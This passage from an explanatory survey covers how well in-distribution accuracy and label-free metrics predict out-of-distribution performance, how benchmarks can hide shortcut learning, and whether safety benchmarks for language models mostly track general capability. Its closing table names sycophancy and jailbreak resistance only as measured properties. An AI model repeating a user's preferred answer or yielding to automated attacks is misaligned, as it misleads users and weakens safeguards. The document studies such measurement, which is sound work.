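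We can't calculate these adjusted scores from the averaged matrix alone. Applying the standard formula for a correlation with a residual to the three cells above gives 0.12 for corrupted error, not 0.01. The formula holds within one dataset pair but not necessarily for averages over many, and the fitted line uses the errors themselves while the matrix uses ranks. The adjustment is also incomplete if OOD error rises with ID error along a curve, because the residuals from a straight line then still partly depend on ID error.

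A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that account for most of the variation in many metrics, supports this result. One of the four factors it found appears almost only in the OOD metrics and contributes almost nothing to error on corrupted or adversarial data. Testing on artificially altered data therefore seems to be a poor substitute for testing on data from a new source.

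For the company with the tissue slides, this suggests keeping the slides from one of its four hospitals out of training and choosing the model that does best on them. Doing so makes the training set smaller and less varied.

### What the average hides

An average ρ across dataset pairs can hide large differences between them. Suppose a metric's ρ with OOD accuracy is 0.9 on one pair and −0.3 on another. The average is 0.3, but the metric is a strong guide under the first kind of shift, and a developer facing the second would do better to prefer models that score worse on it. The average would also be 0.3 if ρ were 0.3 on both pairs, and the metric would then be a weak but usable guide for each.

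In the 2022 data, networks with better calibration and lower demographic disparity tended to have higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals from different camera locations. On FMoW, which has satellite images from different years and regions, such networks tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Both correlations were strong, so it is fair to say that calibration doesn't predict OOD error on average, but misleading to say so about either dataset. Wenzel and colleagues also found that better calibration on held-out OOD data, which Wald and colleagues had proposed in 2021 as a sign of robustness, went with lower OOD error on OfficeHome and higher OOD error on DomainNet.

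The 0.49 for ID error hides variety too, even though ID error was consistently the best ID predictor. When Wenzel and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy for all 172 pairs, they saw four patterns:

- OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy. This is the relation that Miller and colleagues had suggested in 2021 might be general. It holds on OfficeHome, DomainNet and three of the single-pair tasks.
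- Networks have almost the same ID accuracy, often close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracy. This is typical of SVIRO and of Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.
- All networks do badly on the OOD data, whatever their ID accuracy. This happens on some Terra Incognita pairs.
- ID and OOD accuracy look unrelated, as on the other Terra Incognita pairs.

About half the tasks have a clear relation, and most of the others have a patchy one or none. We would expect such a mixture to average near 0.5, but that average may not be typical of any task in it. They never saw a clear falling trend, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy. This conclusion is less reassuring for the company with the tissue slides, because on the real hospital data, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy performed very differently at the new hospital.

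The direction of a shift also matters. Error on corrupted images predicted out-of-distribution error better for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches or simulations, and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real images and tested on artificial ones.

Later work has found similar instability on a smaller scale. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) fine-tuned 11 networks on Kvasir-Capsule, a Norwegian set of images from swallowable cameras, and tested them on two outside datasets. The networks' ranking on Kvasir-Capsule agreed substantially with their ranking on Galar, from Germany, but only weakly with their ranking on Capsule Vision 2024, whose test images come from a hospital in Delhi. Averaging the two correlation coefficients would have suggested moderate agreement with both. The best network on Kvasir-Capsule also ranked first on one outside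 dataset but near the middle on the other. Part of Galar was recorded with the same camera model as Kvasir-Capsule, which may explain why those two rankings agreed better.

Validating on held-out OOD data doesn't always work either. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether networks recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. It compares two ways of choosing a model, by ID validation accuracy and by accuracy on one combination left out of training. ID accuracy was usually the better guide, although the models it selected were on average 9.26% less accurate than the best ones. A single left-out combination may be too narrow a sample of those the network will encounter, whereas Wenzel and colleagues could often average over several datasets.

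### Predicting accuracy without labels

When images from the new source have no labels, developers can use label-free metrics like the ten in ODP-Bench. Yu and colleagues (2025) called a metric effective on a dataset if its ρ with true accuracy was above 0.7.

Some earlier studies had reported correlations mostly above 0.95 for such metrics, but had compared only models that share an architecture. An invented example shows why those models are easier to rank. Suppose architecture P is overconfident by 20 points and architecture Q by 3. Three P models have accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, so their average confidence is 80%, 85% and 90%. Three Q models have accuracies of 68%, 73% and 78%, so their average confidence is 71%, 76% and 81%. Within each architecture, confidence ranks the models perfectly because they are all overconfident by the same amount. Across all six, ρ between confidence and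 accuracy is 0.03, and the most confident model is a P model with 70% accuracy, while the most accurate is a Q model with 78%.

A developer who picks from a public collection usually chooses among different architectures, so Yu and colleagues computed ρ across architectures. The mix of models differs between their datasets. The ImageNet pool has 109 ready-made models of many kinds, while the pool for PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, has only two architectures, each with three kinds of pre-training.

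They single out four metrics as relatively good overall. The averages and counts below follow from their published coefficients.

| Metric | What it measures on the new data | Average ρ | Effective on | Lowest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Thresholded Confidence | Share of images on which confidence exceeds a threshold learned from validation data | 0.68 | 19 of 29 | −0.10 |
| Agreement | How often models agree with each other's predictions | 0.67 | 20 of 29 | −0.64 |
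| COTT | How far the predicted labels are from the mix of labels in the validation data | 0.59 | 18 of 29 | −0.88 |
| Neighbourhood Invariance | How often a prediction survives small changes to the image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 | −0.79 |

These averages have the same problem as Wenzel and colleagues' matrix. Agreement has a ρ of 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but −0.64 on Camelyon17, the tissue slides, where Average Thresholded Confidence gets only 0.30. Two metrics that do worse overall work well on Camelyon17, but the company in the example couldn't have known that in advance.

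Yu and colleagues conclude that current metrics work well on artificial corruption but badly on natural shifts. Their coefficients don't fully fit this conclusion. Nine of the ten metrics are effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only four are effective on corrupted ImageNet and two on a smaller version of it, both at the highest severity. Nine are also effective on NICO++, where the shift is a real change of background.

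The metrics fail worst on three datasets where the test images come from a group that contradicts a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Most blond people in the CelebA training photographs are women. Models learn this and then confidently classify blond men as not blond, so a metric based on confidence gives the wrong models high scores. No metric was effective on CelebA, and only one was effective on each of the other two datasets. To test whether the shortcut causes these failures, Yu and colleagues split PACS by category, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut. The average ρ of five metrics stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

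Changes in class frequencies may contribute to these failures, since COTT and its simpler relative COT assume that those frequencies stay similar. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that COT becomes less reliable when the classes in the test data are very unbalanced, while plain average confidence remains reliable.

Another problem is that ρ covers the whole ranking, while developers mostly care about the top. On ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because an earlier model misclassified them, the metric MaNo had a ρ of only 0.42 in one analysis (0.21 in the main results), yet nine of the 11 models it ranked highest were among the best 11. Most models do badly on ImageNet-A, and MaNo's errors were mostly in how it ordered those models.

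ODP-Bench's ten metrics don't include plain in-distribution validation accuracy, so the benchmark measures how well label-free metrics rank models, but not whether they improve on the metric developers already have.

### A replacement for validation accuracy

Liu and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 for a metric they call neuron activation coverage. The idea comes from software testing, where code that no test has run is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs. They suspected that a network is more likely to make mistakes when its neurons enter states that rarely occurred on the training data.

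The metric needs no data from the new source, and works as follows:

1. For each training image, multiply a neuron's output by a gradient that reflects how much the neuron influences the network's prediction and how confident that prediction is. Squash the result to a number between 0 and 1, the neuron's state.
2. Estimate how densely the training images fill each part of the range from 0 to 1. A part counts as fully covered once the density reaches a set threshold, and as partly covered below it.
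3. Average the coverage over the whole range, then over all neurons.

A network whose neurons have used more of their range gets a higher score. Liu and colleagues compared this score with ID validation accuracy on four datasets. Besides ρ with OOD accuracy across checkpoints, they recorded the OOD accuracy of the checkpoint that each metric chose. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Network | ρ, validation accuracy | ρ, coverage | OOD accuracy, chosen by validation accuracy | OOD accuracy, chosen by coverage | OOD accuracy, best checkpoint |
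|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Smaller vision transformer | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.2% | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| Larger vision transformer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Coverage had the higher ρ in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset. The exception was ResNet-50 on VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, where coverage also chose a checkpoint 1.3 points less accurate. The gains were small. Selection regret fell from 3.1 points to 2.1 for the larger vision transformer, the best result of the four networks, and hardly changed for ResNet-50.

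Each coefficient is computed from only about 17 checkpoints from one training run, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. The experiment is also about when to stop training one network, a narrower problem than choosing between networks of different design. Coverage may be less useful for choosing between designs, because their typical levels of coverage could differ, just as P and Q had different levels of confidence. ODP-Bench, two years later, doesn't include coverage.

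### Scoring language models before post-training

For a developer of language models, post-training is similar to a change of source because it changes how the model behaves. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) starts from the observation that accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlates only weakly with performance on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical answers, after post-training.

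A pre-trained model usually can't write a good answer to an open-ended question because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, but it may be able to recognise one. The paper therefore uses 28,683 pairs of answers of similar length. In each pair, one answer meets every criterion in a list that comes with the question, and the other was written to break between one and five of them. The model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. The pairs come from four domains: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

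The paper scored 16 pre-trained models, with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and compared these scores with their instruction-tuned versions' results on ordinary benchmarks in the same domains. The Pearson correlation reached 0.91 for complex instructions.

This pool is more demanding than a set of near-identical models, but its variety makes the result harder to interpret. Larger models tend to do better both before and after post-training, so some of the correlation may reflect size. Developers also use different post-training methods, and a developer that is good at pre-training may also be good at post-training. A residual analysis like Wenzel and colleagues', with size or a general benchmark in place of ID accuracy, would show how much predictive value the new score adds.

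Some weak models also did worse than guessing, which would get 50% of the pairs right. Even on the easier pairs, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% and Gemma3-4B 45.4%. Weak models may be struggling with the question format, in which case the score partly measures how well a model handles the format as well as how well it recognises a good answer.

A small experiment avoids one of these problems by giving three models the same post-training, reinforcement learning on HealthBench. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B third, as their earlier scores had predicted. Ranking the models by size alone would have put Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Qwen3-4B. But a random guess gets the order of three models right one time in six, and a developer might have favoured Qwen3-4B anyway because it is from a newer generation.

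## When ID and OOD accuracy rise together, is the benchmark at fault?

A high ρ between ID and OOD accuracy is useful for choosing a model, but researchers also use OOD datasets to test whether models rely on shortcuts. If a shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, it should lower ρ. Some researchers therefore take a strong positive correlation as a sign that the OOD dataset is unsuitable for detecting shortcuts.

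### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed how regular the relation can be. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They first applied the probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This doesn't change the order of the models, so it has no effect on ρ, but it makes the trends straighter. These are some of their results:

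| Training data | OOD test data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images of the same ten classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a reconstruction of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
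| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | New camera locations, pre-trained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but their OOD accuracy rose steadily with their ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's hyperparameters, training time or number of training images almost always moved it along the line relating the two.

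Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals, was an exception. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital, and the spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added independently to every pixel, where R² was 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

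Their explanation starts from a simple model of the data, in which each of two classes forms a round normal cloud and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so moving the means barely matters. The probit of OOD accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of ID accuracy. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy has about 75.8% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has about 91.9%.

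In this theory, every feature loses the same share of its signal, and the direction of the shift does not depend on what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can fail if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A shortcut that fails under the shift is a milder case, because the shift affects a feature that many of the models have learned to use but not others.

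### The puzzle

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that uses the tube as a shortcut can score well on images from the same source but miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

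Researchers have proposed many training methods that are meant to generalise better to new sources, often by discouraging a model from using features whose relation to the label varies between sources. The natural comparison is ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data and uses whatever features help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test bed with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms, to make such comparisons fair (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all the datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model.

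So a benchmark that should rank models that rely on shortcuts near the bottom often ranks ordinarily trained models at or near the top. Shortcuts may be rare in real data, or do little harm. Or they may be common, but the OOD test sets lack the changes that would make them harmful.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data, including shortcuts, and still do well on the OOD data.

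### An example with two features

Suppose a label is either +1 or −1, and a model sees two features. Each feature equals the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first feature is stable, and the second is a shortcut. The model multiplies them by cos θ and sin θ, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. The squares of the two weights add to 1, so the noise in the sum always has a standard deviation of 1. ID accuracy is therefore Φ(cos θ + sin θ), where Φ converts a probit back into a share.

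At θ = 0° the model does not use the shortcut. At 45° it weights both features equally, which gives the highest ID accuracy, so ordinary training would tend towards 45°.

If the shortcut keeps only a share r of its signal in the OOD data, OOD accuracy becomes Φ(cos θ + r sin θ). A negative r means the shortcut points to the wrong label.

| Data | θ = 0° | θ = 22.5° | θ = 45° | ρ with ID accuracy |
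|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (r = 1) | 84.1% | 90.4% | 92.1% | |
| OOD, r = 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.1% | 89.8% | +1 |
| OOD, r = 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% | +0.5 |
| OOD, r = 0 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 76.0% | −1 |
| OOD, r = −1 | 84.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | −1 |

With r = 0.8, the shortcut is less reliable, and the model that uses it most loses 2.3 points of accuracy while the model that doesn't use it loses none. But the shortcut is still informative, so the three models keep their order. A benchmark built from these data would reward the shortcut, although a researcher could tell which models relied on it by comparing how much accuracy each one lost.

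With r = −1, the order reverses and the model that relies most on the shortcut does no better than chance. The order also reverses at much higher values of r. For these three models, ρ is −1 whenever r is below about 0.2, and it stays at +1 as long as r is above about 0.67. A shift can therefore lower some models' accuracy without being large enough to change which model comes first.

### The conditions and the audit

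Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) had already stated a similar condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A benchmark is reliable if the non-causal correlations with the label either reverse in the OOD data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. In the example, r is negative in the first case and close enough to zero in the second. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and concludes that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. If so, a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line does not meet the conditions.

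Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied this reasoning to datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from practical applications. Most showed accuracy on the line, so the team judged them misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. They identified only a few as well specified. They also found shortcuts outside image classification, in Civil Comments, a set of about two million public comments from news sites. To find better test data, they suggest looking for natural interventions. A pandemic, for instance, could change which patients get a chest X-ray and on which machine, breaking a long-standing link between machine and diagnosis.

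Researchers deliberately built a reversal into Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours, where the colour is a shortcut to the label. The colour usually points to the right label in two of the three standard versions and to the wrong one in the third. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods had high accuracy on the first two versions and poor accuracy on the third. Adding another version in which the colour usually pointed to the right label left a large gap between the worst result and the typical one. Adding one in which it usually pointed to the wrong label made the gap much smaller, since the models could then learn from the reversed colours too. Whether a test set exposes a shortcut therefore also depends on the training data.

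Stanford HAI reports three recommendations from the team: prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, don't rely on averages across datasets, and don't select models on evaluations that differ from the intended use. The first is risky as a general rule, because accuracy on the line depends on which models are compared as well as on the dataset.

For example, suppose three models all have θ = 30°, so they rely on the shortcut equally. They differ only in quality, meaning how much noise they add to the sum. The first adds none, while the second and third add noise with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.33, which reduces the probit of their accuracy to 80% and 60% of the first model's. Suppose also that the shortcut fully reverses in the OOD data.

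| | Best model | Middle model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 91.4% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| OOD accuracy (r = −1) | 64.3% | 61.5% | 58.7% |

The shift clearly exposes the shortcut here, since all three models lose more than 20 points. But ρ is still +1 because the models keep the same ranking, so a researcher who looked only at ρ would reject a good test set.

When models vary widely in quality, differences in overall skill can easily outweigh differences in shortcut use. Miller and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of their models, for instance by training some on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and others on 80%. Accuracy on the line is stronger evidence against a benchmark if the models are about equally good but differ in how much they use the shortcut, which is an argument for building model pools that vary in only one property.

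### Subsets where better models do worse

Even if accuracy on the line holds for a whole test set, it may not hold for every part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data and measure their accuracy on held-out ID examples.
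2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix the number of OOD examples to select.
4. Give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen number.

The correlations are Pearson coefficients on probit-transformed accuracies, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Spearman's ρ and reached the same conclusions. They call a correlation weak if it is between −0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation below −0.3; the shares are calculated from the counts.

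| OOD data | Examples | Largest negative subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS, one of four photograph collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
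| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, where the models had to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000 images. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images. For PACS, it was 0.81 overall, and only a small subset clearly went against the trend.

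If the models with the best overall accuracy are worse for an identifiable group of patients, a hospital that chooses a model by its overall accuracy harms that group. But an algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so these results need careful checking.

### Could the search create the result?

Suppose every model had the same chance of classifying a given image correctly. The better models would still, by luck, misclassify some images more often than the worse models did, and a search could collect thousands of those images. But the negative correlation would disappear when new models were tested on them, because it came from chance.

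Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models into three groups, one to select the examples, one to tune the method and one to compute the final correlations. A correlation of −0.60 on models that played no part in the selection is hard to attribute to luck. Because related models may make the same mistakes, the researchers also selected examples using some architecture families and tested on others. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

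They compared the OODSelect subsets with two simpler selections. ID and OOD accuracy had a strong positive correlation on random subsets, as on the full test sets. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, which suggests that OODSelect finds something other than hard examples. They also ran the search separately for each subset size, and the resulting subsets overlapped much more than random ones would.

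These checks make a good case that the pattern is a stable property of the models and the data. It doesn't follow that an unreliable shortcut causes it, as the two-feature example shows. Take θ = 0° and θ = 45° again, and test both models on ordinary ID data, with no shift at all. They classify the images as follows:

| | Share of ID images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 81.5% |
| Only the 45° model right | 10.7% |
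| Only the 0° model right | 2.7% |
| Both models wrong | 5.2% |

Removing the 10.7% of images that only the 45° model gets right leaves 89% of them, on which the 0° model has an accuracy of 94.2%, the 22.5° model 93.1% and the 45° model 91.2%, so ρ with ID accuracy is −1. Any new model between 0° and 45° would fit the same pattern, so the subset would pass the test on unseen models. Yet the second feature is just as reliable here as it was in training. In a few images its noise happens to point the wrong way, and those images are enough to reverse the ranking once a search has removed the images where the feature helps.

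The example also shows why the size of a negative subset is a poor measure of the harm. Nearly all of that 89% are images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Adding them changes every model's accuracy in the same way, so it doesn't change the ranking. The reversal comes entirely from 2.7% of the images. A subset of 55,000 X-rays with a negative correlation therefore need not contain 55,000 patients for whom the better models do worse. Running the same search on held-out ID images would be a useful control, because only a larger or stronger reversal in the OOD data would suggest that the shift is responsible.

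Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a photograph of a dog is labelled as a cat, a better model is more likely to classify it as a dog and be marked wrong. Comparing with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because an example that nearly every model gets wrong can't distinguish good models from bad ones, whatever its label.

A further experiment does count against wrong labels as the explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description of each class, without training them on the ID data. Models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS and 0.84 on Terra Incognita. If the subsets consisted largely of mislabelled images, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The result fits better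 with a pattern that models learn from the ID training data. The researchers warn that this does not show vision-language models are robust, since the ID data and the subset may both be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

The best evidence for a shortcut would be a recognisable group of examples on which it fails. For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. As evidence, they show that 68% of images in the selected subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full test set. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and it shows only that the group is overrepresented in the subset. Computing the correlation for all the patients in that group, without searching for a subset, would be a more direct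 test.

For the other image datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images. They concede that the results were inconsistent. The descriptions for VLCS, which contains everyday photographs, included "x-ray or radiographic". They also note that people may be unable to perceive or name some features that models use.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of example. In the conference abstract they weakened this to "can be", which the evidence supports better.

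### Negative correlations from noisy labels

The sign of the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't prove whether a benchmark detects shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, for example, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced negative correlations by adding wrong labels to the training data.

Their explanation relies on memorisation. Large networks often train until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The features that determine the class can't help fit a wrong label, so the network has to use irrelevant ones, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. This may do little damage on ID data, but if the nuisance features shift in the OOD data, each one the network uses can push its prediction in the wrong direction.

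Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The average shift opposes these weights with strength γ, and varies around its average with a standard deviation of at most σ. Let C be the largest score the classifier gives to any example it assigns to the positive class. If C is below τγk, the shift flips a positive prediction with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

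Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

For instance, suppose τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 4. With 20 nuisance features, Γ is 0.9, so at least 59% of these predictions flip. With 40 features, Γ is 3.2 and at least 96% flip. Adding training data with the same rate of wrong labels gives the classifier more errors to memorise. In the paper's simulations, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy, but raised both when labels were clean.

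The researchers tested the idea on more realistic data, using a version of the FMoW satellite images in which networks can use the region as a shortcut to predict the label. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation, and used the original FMoW test set as OOD data.

| Training labels | Memorised all training labels? | ID and OOD accuracy |
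|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rise together |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No, because of early stopping, regularisation or smaller networks | Rise together, less closely |

All three groups of networks had access to the same shortcut, but the correlation was negative only when they had also memorised noisy labels. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that shortcuts without label noise are not enough to make it negative. They also found evidence that the correlation would not have been negative on these datasets without the shortcut. But treating the correlation as a measure of shortcut use would have been misleading for the third group, where it turned positive although the shortcut was still in the training data.

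The two-feature example suggests how this can be consistent with the claim that accuracy on the line disappears when a test set exposes shortcuts. The original FMoW test set lacks the artificial link between region and label, but it doesn't reverse that link, and some natural link may remain. The shortcut may still have predicted labels well enough to keep the models that used it ahead. The 400 networks also differed in size and training, and differences in overall quality would push the correlation up.

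A researcher who finds a negative correlation can check for memorisation by repeating the analysis on copies of the same models saved earlier in training. If the sign changes, noisy labels are a likely cause. A correlation near zero may arise because the test set has few truly different images, which can obscure the relation between ID and OOD accuracy even if no shortcut is involved. Camelyon17 shows no clear linear relation between the two, but this may not make it a good test for shortcuts, because many of its images come from the same slides and resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a small number of images, and OOD accuracy became much more variable.

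Researchers who are worried about a particular shortcut can measure it directly. For the collapsed lungs, they could mark the chest tubes in both sets of images and compare how well a tube predicts the diagnosis in each. This would give an estimate of r that doesn't depend on which models are in the pool.

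## Do safety benchmarks measure the properties they name?

Like OOD test sets, safety benchmarks for language models can give a model a high score for a reason the designers didn't intend. For example, a test of bias may reward careful reading, and a test of honesty may reward knowing more facts. Fairness in an answer is harder to label than a chest tube in an X-ray, so researchers look for unintended influences in the correlations between benchmarks.

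### Concepts and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a layout for such correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures each of several concepts (traits) by each of several methods and correlates all the results. The invented example below has two concepts, fairness and honesty, and two methods. One method is multiple choice. In the other, models write free answers and a second language model, called a judge, scores them.

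| | Fairness, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Fairness, free answers | Honesty, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, multiple choice | 1.00 | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.60 | 1.00 | | |
| Fairness, free answers | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 | |
| Honesty, free answers | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes three questions from this framework. Convergent validity requires measures of the same concept to correlate strongly even when the methods differ. Here those correlations are only 0.35 and 0.40. Discriminant validity requires them to be higher than the correlations between different concepts. They are higher when the different concepts are also measured by different methods (0.15 and 0.10), but not when the method is shared (0.60 and 0.65). This method effect suggests that the scores depend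 more on the method than on the concept being tested.

The four correlations between different concepts average 0.375, and so do the two correlations within a concept. A researcher who compared only these averages, ignoring the methods, would conclude that the benchmarks don't distinguish fairness from honesty, although the two concepts separate clearly when only correlations between benchmarks with different methods are compared.

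Nobody has measured every safety concept by every method, so researchers have to work with an incomplete version of this matrix.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first large test of discriminant validity for safety benchmarks. They wanted to know whether the benchmarks rank models by general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise, and present the rise as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

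1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.
2. Rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. A model's value on it is its capability score.
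4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with the sign set so that higher means safer, and compute ρ with the capability score. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

The component accounts for 70.8% of the variance, so one number conveys most of the differences between these models. The paper reports correlations as percentages, which means that its 78.7% for MT-Bench is a ρ of 0.787. These are some of the results:

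| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced models | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, as scored by a judge | 0.787 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Answering correctly when the text contradicts or confirms a stereotype | 0.768 |
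| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer, by their own votes | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.285 |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests despite an automatically generated attack | −0.284 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.499 |
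| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capability. MT-Bench's correlation with capability, 0.787, is higher than the 0.675 average they report between pairs of capability benchmarks, so MT-Bench looks like a capability benchmark itself.

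The 0.675 is between two single benchmarks and the 0.787 is between a benchmark and a combination of 12, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Combining benchmarks cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, which raises the correlation. If a thirteenth capability benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of the 12, we would expect it to correlate at about 0.81 with their average. By that standard, MT-Bench is about as correlated with capability as an ordinary capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena is noticeably less so.

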